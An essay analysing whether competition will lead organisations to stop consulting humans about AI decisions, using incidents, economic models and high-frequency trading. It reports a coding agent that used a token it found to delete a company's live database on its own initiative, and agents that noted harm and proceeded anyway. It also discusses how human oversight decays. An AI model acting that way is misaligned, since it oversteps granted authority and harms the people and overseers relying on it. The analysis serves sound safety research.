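# Competitive pressure to stop consulting humans in AI-driven decisions

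## The claim that competition will end consultation

Companies, armies and governments now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as well as advise, so they must decide when a system should consult a person. Consultation means that the system stops and waits for a person's decision before its action takes effect. Some people hope that humans can hand over decisions a few at a time and still have their intentions followed, because the AI will ask whenever those intentions are unclear. Critics argue that competition will prevent this. In their view, a firm or state that keeps consulting people expects to lose ground to rivals that have stopped, and this competitive pressure leads it to hand over one decision after another until its AI consults nobody.

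### A deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming work over many steps, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was doing a routine task when it chose "entirely on its own initiative" to fix a problem by deleting the database.

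Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the data. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a long-lived access token (a string that works like a password) on disk and used it to send a delete command to Railway's programming interface. The interface ran the command immediately, with no way to undo it. People who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the same action. Railway later recovered the data. It has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

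People could have had a hand in that deletion in several ways, and arguments about "human control" often run them together.

| Form of involvement | Meaning | In the PocketOS case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | The system stops for a person's decision before an action takes effect | The agent asks before it sends the delete command, and waits |
| Selective consultation | The system stops only for uncertain, grave or hard-to-reverse decisions | The agent edits code freely but asks before it deletes live data |
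| Supervision | A person watches a system that acts without asking, and can interrupt it | A developer follows the agent's log and can halt it |
| Standing limits | Bounds that people set in advance stop or block the system automatically | The token does not permit deletion, or deleted data stay recoverable for 48 hours |
| Nominal approval | A person formally approves a decision without examining it enough to change it | A developer clicks "yes" to the deletion as to forty harmless requests before it |
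| Full autonomy | The system acts with no consultation, no effective supervision and no binding standing limits | The agent deletes the data and nothing stands in its way |

The actual incident closely resembled the case in the bottom row. The deletion took nine seconds, so supervision would have been little use. Railway's fix was mainly a standing limit, but the company also reserves one kind of action for people. According to its documentation, the command that deletes files from a storage volume will not run when an AI agent invokes it. Competition played no visible part in the original gap. The interface carried out deletions without confirmation because automated scripts had always relied on it to do so.

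The model's ability did not make this arrangement necessary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without its user, and treats it as a deliberate choice. The essay sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks and can take over at any point. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and acts over long stretches, an approver accepts or rejects what the agent proposes, and an observer watches. The same model can work under any of these arrangements, and a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which grows with the tools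 an agent can reach. In the PocketOS case, the token increased the agent's agency, but the agent had autonomy because it was not required to ask.

The critics can accept all of this. Their claim is about which design choices survive once rivals are free to choose differently.

### The hopeful view

Incremental delegation means handing decisions to AI a few at a time and extending its authority as it proves reliable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that organisations ordinarily adopt technology this way, trusting a system with consequential decisions only after it has performed well in less critical work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything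 important to do.

An AI system can rely on people's earlier answers for familiar tasks. When a task is unfamiliar and the system is unsure what people want, it asks them, and the answer can guide similar decisions later. This lets people direct the system in situations that nobody foresaw when they deployed it. The questions should also become rarer as answers accumulate, which limits the time spent on consultation as the system takes on more work.

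For this to work, the system has to recognise when it is unsure. Narayanan and Kapoor point to research on systems that learn to pass decisions to a person according to their uncertainty or risk, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* still lists when to consult as an open question and suggests that agent and user may need a training period together. PocketOS had a different problem. According to Railway, no one had decided, after a run of good work, that the agent could now manage live databases. The agent found a token that happened to grant that authority, bypassing the gradual process.

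### Five premises

The rejoinder can grant that patient delegation might succeed for an organisation with no rivals. Its case against everyone else rests on five premises:

1. Asking people costs time and money.
2. A rival that does not ask gains enough to matter.
3. Those who fall behind copy the rival or disappear.
4. No outside force, such as a regulator, a court or an agreement among the rivals, stops this.
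5. Each step makes the next likelier, until the system has full autonomy.

Consultation will end if asking humans takes time or money, skipping it brings a real advantage, that advantage spreads, and nobody intervenes. Full autonomy does not follow from this, because a firm that has stopped asking can still monitor its systems and keep standing limits on them. The argument for full autonomy also depends on the claim that each step makes the next more likely, and its advocates give quite different reasons for believing that.

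*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes this claim through a story about corporations and militaries, which it labels speculative. People check an AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years with nothing to correct, they drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". A company whose AI has produced good advertisements from detailed descriptions for a year finds that it can simply order a new campaign. The AI needs wider powers to carry out such vague orders, so it gets access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and authority to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes lose to those that accept them. The story rests on a broader, disputed evolutionary argument about which AI systems will spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on that argument and also describes strong pressures to cede control to AIs and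 reduce human oversight.

Consultation is hard to defend when it never changes the outcome, because a manager can see the time it takes but no benefit, so cutting it looks sensible. Yet a clean record is poor evidence about rare disasters. If a system has made 1,000 independent decisions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That rate hardly matters for placing advertisements, but it does for deleting databases, and a manager who dropped the check may not discover the problem for years.

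Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a wider version of the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede substantial control to AI, perhaps far enough to become uncompetitive. They also expect states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind states that do not. The shift does not require AI systems to plot. It also reinforces itself, because firms and workers who expect a task to be automated soon have less reason to train people to do it, which leaves fewer people able to take the decision back.

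Kulveit and colleagues develop their argument most fully in answering the hope that governments will step in. They argue that governments also compete with one another, and that companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion. Even successful intervention may only move the problem, because citizens supported by taxes on AI would depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives, and they acknowledge that individual people still guide most economic activity. To detect a change, they propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption the scenarios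 share.

In legal scholarship, Fagan (2026) predicts in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that company boards will rely less on human oversight of AI, calling its erosion "just a matter of time". Fagan's example is a firm that sells automated tax preparation, using an algorithm that scans the tax code and updates its own advice. The directors must decide whether human specialists should double-check the updates. Once the algorithm outperforms the specialists, Fagan argues, directors could meet their duties merely by making sure that it stays ahead, for instance by confirming that the software is up to date. Nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator's results by hand. Fagan also cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel for the stronger position that the law should, in some areas, push towards taking people out of decisions altogether.

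The claim that competition will end consultation depends less on competition than on the competence of AI systems, and company law is currently an obstacle. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, and Fagan notes that the same limit exists across American jurisdictions. These rules keep humans on the board, but they don't prevent nominal approval, where directors sign whatever the system proposes.

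Consultation can also decay without competition. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on the people who oversee AI agents and find that the job wears down the abilities it requires. Users who face a stream of permission requests stop paying close attention, a condition known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. People who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to step in as the machine does more. A monopolist's staff would have the same problems. So when approvals in an industry become a formality, competition may or may not be the cause. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such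 as rotating overseers and building deliberate pauses into the software, address overseers' fatigue but not competitive pressure.

### Control without approval

Narayanan and Kapoor concede to the critics that requiring a person to review and approve every AI decision would remove most of the benefit of automation. Either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the arrangement "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". They call this an extreme model of oversight and instead defend the range of controls between approving everything and leaving safety to the AI. These include audits before and during use, monitoring that brings in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, circuit breakers that halt it at a preset threshold, access rights limited to what a task needs, and actions that people can reverse. They also include escalation when the system is uncertain, which is a form of selective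 consultation.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect these controls to last because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but the added risk discourages them. They also doubt that speed gives incautious firms much advantage. Hendrycks conservatively estimates that computer hardware runs a million times faster than human neurons, so one second of human thought would correspond to 11 days of machine thought. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most work does not depend on rapid reactions, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. The raw ratio is certainly a bad measure of what a company loses by consulting people. The company loses the hours that work stands still, which depend on how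 often the system asks and how quickly someone answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that history supports regulation more than fatalism. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early airlines all neglected safety, and they could do so because much of the harm was externalised, meaning that it fell on people other than the one who made the bad decision. Once regulation made companies bear those costs, they stopped competing at the expense of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same link between safety and commercial success among self-driving car companies. They give social media as a counterexample. TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, regulators were slow, and market forces arguably failed to protect the public, partly because social harms are so hard to trace to a particular product. Their optimism therefore applies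 best where people can see who caused the damage.

They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is a large omission here, since an army that pauses for a human decision may lose the engagement, and no customer or court is in a position to punish an army that doesn't pause. For civilian AI, they see no straightforward reason for countries to race, because accidents caused by lax rules mostly hurt the country with those rules. As a comparison, they note that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but never in nuclear power.

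The two camps are partly arguing about different things. They nearly agree that competition will either eliminate human approval of each action or reduce it to a formality. Kulveit and colleagues say little about single approvals because their subject is human influence over the economy, culture and the state as a whole, which they think can gradually disappear even while every AI system does what its owner asked. A company whose agents consult the owner on every serious decision could still replace its entire workforce, and so add to the loss of influence they fear. Conversely, a hosting company could abolish approval prompts and still keep firm control of its agents through narrow access rights and reversible deletions.

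Disagreement remains over selective consultation and standing limits. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms that drop these controls should suffer losses that others notice, and firms should add or restore controls after accidents. Hendrycks's account implies that firms will drop a control that has caught nothing for a year, and that competition will keep them from restoring it. Railway fits the first prediction because it added a limit soon after the damage. But that limit, a 48-hour delay before data is erased, barely inconveniences customers and doesn't slow agents down. A harder test is whether firms keep a control that slows work every day when a rival has already removed it.

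## When asking a person pays: a worked model

When a rival drops a slow control, such as asking a person, a firm has to work out what its own control is worth. Some consultation is worth the money even if no competitor does it, while some would be a waste of money even for a monopolist. Simple arithmetic can distinguish these cases and show where competitive pressure affects the decision.

### The break-even rule

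Suppose an AI system makes many similar decisions, such as approving refunds. It gets a share e of them wrong, and each error causes a loss L. A person who reviews every decision catches a share d of the errors, so each review prevents an expected loss of e × d × L. The firm paying for the review counts only the share s of that loss that it would bear itself. If c is the cost of asking, including whatever the firm loses while the decision waits, then asking pays the firm when

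s × e × d × L > c

Suppose the AI errs in 1% of decisions, a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, each error costs $10,000, and each review costs $20. If the firm bears the whole loss, a review saves it $60 on average, for a net gain of $40. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Case | s | e | d | Value of one review | At a cost of $20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
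| Starting point | 1 | 1% | 60% | $60 | Asking pays |
| Most of the harm falls on others | 0.2 | 1% | 60% | $12 | Asking loses $8 |
| The reviewer misses most errors | 1 | 1% | 13.6% | $13.60 | Asking loses $6.40 |
| The AI rarely errs | 1 | 0.1% | 60% | $6 | Asking loses $14 |

These failures need different remedies. When most of the harm falls on other people, the review still prevents $60 of damage for $20, but $48 of the benefit goes to them. The firm will start consulting a person again if a court, a regulator or an insurer makes it bear more than a third of the loss.

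The firm with the inattentive reviewer already bears the whole loss, so increasing its share of the loss can't give it a reason to ask. Its reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A law that forced the firm to ask would produce only nominal approval. Review becomes worth its cost again once people catch more than 20% of the errors, so the firm has to improve the review, for instance by giving people fewer decisions and better information.

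If the AI errs once in a thousand decisions, there may be no problem to fix. The review costs more than it saves for everyone concerned, and a firm is right to drop it. But if each error loses $100,000, the review is worth $60 again, so a firm has reason to keep asking a person about large refunds after it stops asking about small ones.

Competitive pressure acts mainly by raising c, the cost of asking a person. A two-hour wait costs little when customers have no faster alternative, but it can lose the sale once a rival answers immediately. At the model's starting values, c could triple before the firm should stop asking.

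The rule also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they reject 1% of the AI's correct decisions and each mistake costs $2,000, the firm loses about $20 per review, which halves its gain. The problem grows as the AI improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions they might reject.

### What a human reviewer adds

Research on people working with AI suggests that this problem is real. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly on AI that predated today's generative models. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat people alone when they were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

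Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

A firm thinking of removing its reviewers would compare the combination of reviewer and AI with the AI alone, so these results are evidence against keeping reviewers wherever the AI is clearly stronger. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The experiments also measured performance on whole tasks, and a reviewer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse may still stop the rare one that deletes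 a database. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That finding is exploratory, but it supports asking people only about the decisions they are good at.

Fewer studies measure d directly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At that rate, a review in the worked example is worth $25 to $33, so asking a person barely pays.

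*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a figure close to the 60% assumed above. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Some of what they let through was fairly harmless, however. Thirty of 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

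The catch rate also depends on the error rate, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory version of airport baggage screening in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and real airport screeners have the same weakness, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls difficult to mitigate. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1% and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 30% as a result, a review is worth $3, half the figure in the table. A manager who sees only the errors that reviewers catch cannot tell how much of a decline in that number comes from better AI and how much from worse reviewing.

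A reviewer can also check more or less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer checking AI-drafted financial statements, where looking up one line took three minutes and a missed error meant ten hours lost. Looking up all nine lines caught every error and saved time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. A single lookup caught 32% of errors, so under the same assumptions it would save time overall above a fault rate of about 1.6%. A firm under pressure therefore has good reason to make its reviews shallower before it abolishes them, and outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a slide into nominal approval.

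### Letting the AI choose when to ask

Now suppose the AI flags the 5% of decisions that contain 80% of its errors. Out of 1,000 decisions with ten errors, it sends 50 to a person, and eight of those are wrong. The error rate among flagged decisions is 16%, so each review is worth $960 and still costs $20. The other 950 decisions contain two errors. Reviewing them would be worth less than $13 each, so even a firm with no rivals would not review them. Reviewing everything nets the firm $40,000 per 1,000 decisions, and reviewing only the flagged ones nets $47,000.

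Flagging multiplies the value of a review by 16, which is enough to make review pay in all three cases where it failed in the table. A flagged review is worth $192 to the firm that bears a fifth of the harm, about $218 to the firm with the inattentive reviewer, and $96 to the firm whose AI rarely errs. Selective consultation can therefore pay even where universal approval does not. If one firm has all three problems, though, a flagged review is worth only $4.35, and even selective consultation does not pay.

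Yan's experiment included a version of this arrangement. For one group, a model let through eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, a little less than participants who were asked to approve every action, and spent about 22 seconds less on the task.

The value of asking a person depends on whether the AI is unsure when it is wrong. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this dependence formally. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person cannot override an action the AI takes without asking, so they never get to correct an error the AI makes confidently.

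Confident errors are common in practice. Yan also built a classifier that sorted software tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting files, so that a user could forbid a whole category. It failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence cases to a person cut this only to 11%, while needless interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Flagging low-confidence cases therefore caught about a fifth of the misses, far short of the 80% assumed above. If 5% of decisions contained a fifth of the errors, each flagged review would still be worth $240, so the firm would keep asking, but the other four fifths of the errors would go through unreviewed.

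An AI may also recognise a problem and carry on. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When asked directly, agents with step-by-step reasoning enabled said to stop in 90 to 97% of harmful tasks, against 9 to 15% of nearly identical harmless ones. During the work itself, one model wrote down the conflict in more than 80% of the runs in which it went on to do the harm. In one case it noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker. Asking the agents whether to stop lowered harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points. It seems safer for software to halt the action whenever the agent answers "stop" than to rely on the agent to follow its own answer.

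Having people review some of the unflagged decisions gives partial protection against errors the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. With an AI that detected relatively few errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target when people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did when ordinary reviews of other cases continued. In the worked example, such reviews return less than $13 of value for every $20 they cost, so they are an obvious thing to cut when a rival is gaining. But without them, the firm cannot learn how many errors its AI fails to flag.

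### Two firms

Now suppose two firms share a market and each earns 50 if both consult people. If one firm skips consultation while its rival consults, it takes 10 from the rival, so before counting any harm it earns 60 and the rival earns 40. If both skip, neither gains customers and each earns 50 before harm. A firm that skips then loses h, the part of the expected harm that it bears. The example ignores what a firm saves on reviewers so that it isolates the effect of rivalry.

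At h = 5, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival asks a person, a firm earns 55 by skipping that step and 50 by asking. If its rival skips, the firm earns 45 by skipping and 40 by asking. Both firms therefore skip and earn 45 each, although they would earn 50 each if both asked. Once h exceeds 10, asking earns more whatever the rival does, so both firms ask.

A small change turns this into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to consult if it is confident that the other will. Let h be 10, and let a lone skipper earn 58 before harm and a lone asker earn 35. These payoffs could arise if the slower firm loses customers and its rival wins over only some of them.

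| Game | The firm's choice | Rival asks | Rival skips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma (h = 5) | Ask | 50 | 40 |
| | Skip | 55 | 45 |
| Assurance game (h = 10) | Ask | 50 | 35 |
| | Skip | 48 | 40 |

In the assurance game, a firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. With these numbers, a firm should consult a person if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above five in seven, or about 71%. Two firms that both want to consult can end up not doing so just because each doubts the other will.

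Penalties end the prisoner's dilemma by raising h, the harm the firm itself bears when it skips asking. If skipping causes 15 of harm in total and the firm bears a third of it, h is 5. If the law makes the firm bear four fifths, h is 12 and skipping is no longer profitable. Verification alone would not help here, because a firm that is certain its rival asks still earns more by skipping.

In the assurance game, verification is enough to change both firms' choices. An inspector or a shared log can do this by raising each firm's confidence in the other from 60% to 80%, without changing the payoffs. A penalty could also change both choices, but it would have to raise h above 15 to remove the temptation entirely.

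Firms that meet repeatedly can also escape the prisoner's dilemma if each consults for as long as the other does and threatens to stop for good after the first breach. A firm that cheats gains 5 each quarter until its rival notices, then loses 5 each quarter afterwards. If next quarter's profit is worth 90% of this quarter's, the threat deters cheating that would be detected within six quarters, but not cheating that would take seven to detect. Verification therefore helps even in the prisoner's dilemma, because it shortens the time a firm can profit from cheating.

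### Published models of AI races

Most formal work on AI races studies how fast developers advance, and the step they skip is safety work rather than consulting humans. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

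The outcome depends on how large this risk is compared with the profit from advancing. When the risk is low, a race is the only stable outcome. When it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races earns about 0.340 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.345 by racing, though both firms would prefer mutual restraint.

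Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy by adding a delay between a firm's internal progress and the moment its rival sees it. In the middle range, restraint can then last only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead its rival cannot undo. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. Even when risk is high, the leader keeps racing if safety starts too far behind.

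*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result, because in its model a catastrophe strikes every player, whoever causes it. In the two-firm example, this would mean that if either firm skips, a disaster costs each of them 100. Against a rival that already skips, a firm then ends at −60 if it asks and −50 if it skips. The disaster is included in both figures, so even an enormous loss gives the firm no reason to ask once its rival skips. The loss can deter a firm only if the firm's own restraint lowers the danger. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the risk depends on the leader. Whether consulting a person lowers the danger varies by case. A hospital that checks its own AI's prescriptions protects its patients whatever other hospitals do, but one cautious developer may not prevent a disaster that another causes.

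The incentive to race also depends on how much the winner gains. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing towards artificial general intelligence has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that advocates overestimate the winner's payoff and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a variable. When it is zero, a country that loses safely does as well as one that wins safely, so there is no reason to race. More competitors can strengthen the incentive to race. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

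People do not follow these incentives exactly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps and a safe move one step. Unsafe moves also raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers expected safer play at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so or when they were behind.

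That pattern resembles the assurance game more than the prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests that raising a penalty may achieve less than calculated. The evidence is modest, because the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and the players were not managers responsible for a company.

### Selection and imitation

Unlike the games, Hendrycks's evolutionary argument doesn't assume that firms calculate their best choice, because firms that choose badly shrink. Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: the members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three, and that those under looser constraints will spread fastest because they have more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking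 the law" can do everything that a law-abiding agent can, and more. By the same reasoning, an agent that doesn't have to wait for permission has an advantage over one that does. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will be "selfish", meaning only that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this. Dogs also meet them, yet many breeds are docile because people chose which dogs to breed. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI systems fit that description for now, since people choose which ones to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition need not lead to dangerous products. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they cite the airlines, but they credit passengers' concern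 for safety as well as regulation. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that rival states also want AIs that serve their makers.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AIs dangerous, but only if AIs began copying themselves without human supervision, or "going feral". They also admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many uses and engineers understand its workings poorly.

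They may be right about obedience, but selection could still produce a perfectly obedient AI that hardly ever consults anyone. Breeders get the traits they select for, and a manager who is tired of permission requests will pick the AI that sends fewer of them.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments instead of a formal model. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen asked for a model in which people choose the AIs that please them and can tie an AI's rewards to its performance, as they do with employees. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) partly answers him. In its model, people get a larger share of the gains when AIs compete for their cooperation, but the value of that cooperation falls to zero once the AIs no longer depend on it.

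A simpler calculation estimates how fast market selection could remove consultation. Suppose firms that skip consultation hold 5% of a market, and their odds (their share divided by everyone else's) grow by a fixed percentage each year. To reach half the market, their odds must rise nineteenfold, from 1/19 to 1. This takes about 296 years at 1% a year and about 13 years at 25%. Unless skipping consultation brings a very large advantage, lost customers and bankruptcies work too slowly to explain a change within a few years.

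The model measures time in rounds of selection, and a round lasts a year only because firms grow and shrink at about that pace. If AI systems copied themselves every hour and competed directly, 296 rounds would take about 12 days. Hendrycks has speeds like this in mind when he describes AI generations that pass in minutes. But this is the feral case, and as long as people decide which systems to deploy, a round still takes about a year.

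Fast change must therefore come from imitation, as managers see a rival drop its reviews and do the same within months. Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of inheritance, so on that account this is still natural selection. Boudry and Friederich think that heavy borrowing between companies makes the process less Darwinian. Managers can also misjudge what to copy. They can see that a competitor delivers faster but not the errors that its dropped reviews would have caught, so they may copy a practice that loses money by the break-even rule. Imitation can also make them more cautious, since a rival's public disaster may persuade them to restore a review that had looked pointless after years of clean records at their own company.

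## Stock trading: people left each trade and automatic limits were added

Stock trading has already gone through the change that critics predict for other industries. In December 2010 Mary Schapiro, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. stock market regulator, told a Senate hearing that traders had executed most share volume by hand a decade earlier. By 2010 automated systems executed nearly all orders, often in less than a thousandth of a second. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from about 80% in 2005 to about 25% in 2010.

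High-frequency trading firms, which use very fast automated systems, had also taken over market making on most exchanges by the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. If news raises a share's value to £10.02 while a market maker is offering it at £10.00, anyone can buy at the old price and gain two pence a share until the market maker cancels the offer. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, so a human market maker who had to approve each price change would keep losing money to faster traders.

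A pension fund that holds shares for years faces much less pressure to stop consulting people. Its managers can spend a week deciding whether to buy, then let an algorithm split the purchase into small orders. People at many firms kept making the investment decisions after they were no longer consulted on individual orders.

### What a few microseconds are worth

Races to trade at outdated prices are hard to study because ordinary market data leave out the losers' failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using data that Britain's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained every message between traders and the exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants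 tried to trade on or cancel the same quote at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person's reaction time is at least 20,000 times as long. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the exchange processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived after the loser's.

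The average race was worth about £2. A trader who costs £120 an hour would use that up in one minute of thought, so human approval of these orders would fail the break-even rule even if every rival waited. But races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. The prizes came to roughly £60 million a year in Britain, which Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion).

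Investors pay for the races through wider spreads, because market makers charge for the risk of trading at outdated prices. The cost was about £42 per £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut what investors pay to trade immediately (the cost of liquidity) by 17%. They say that ordinary savers need not worry about a cost this small, and that the move from human to electronic trading has on the whole made trading cheaper. So investors probably gained when firms stopped consulting people on each trade, even though the speed race wasted part of the gain.

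These figures come from one exchange over nine weeks, and the global total is much less certain than the London count. Research on American shares suggests that the opportunities persisted. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) studied 120 shares between 2010 and 2023 and found an average of 68 outdated quotes a day per share that a fast trader could have exploited, with a maximum of 1,211. It didn't count actual races, so its count isn't comparable with the London one. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that futures trades in Chicago also cluster within microseconds of each other, but the public data don't include failed orders, so they can't confirm that traders were racing.

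### Slowing the race

Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of exchanges. Most exchanges trade continuously and process orders one at a time, so someone has to be first even when everyone sees the same news at once. Suppose ten equally fast firms react to a price change that has made one firm's quote outdated. That firm tries to cancel its quote while the other nine try to trade on it, and nine times out of ten one of the nine gets there first.

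Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchanges' computers so they can trade faster. Each firm can improve its odds this way, but once they all have, the odds return to where they started and every firm has spent the money. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* therefore describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma.

Cramton and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Being 10 microseconds faster would matter only if news broke in the last 10 microseconds, or one ten-thousandth, of the interval. Traders who wanted the same outdated quote would also have to compete on price, which would push the price towards the new value. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton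 and Shim added that batching should make the market less prone to very brief crashes.

The Investors Exchange (IEX) in the United States instead delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. It can update the prices of certain resting orders without this delay, so those prices move before a fast trader's order reaches them. Other resting orders don't get this protection.

Neither design has displaced continuous trading. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, but it has attracted only a few per cent of American share trading. In 2020 the SEC rejected a different delay that a rival exchange, Cboe EDGA, had proposed. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long run auctions every few seconds, switched to continuous trading, also in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators have not agreed on what to do, and that the few firms that profit from the race have good reason to preserve it.

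Neither design would bring back human approval. A tenth of a second is about half the time a person needs to react, so for people to consider each order, an auction would have to last far longer than any Cramton and colleagues propose.

### The Flash Crash

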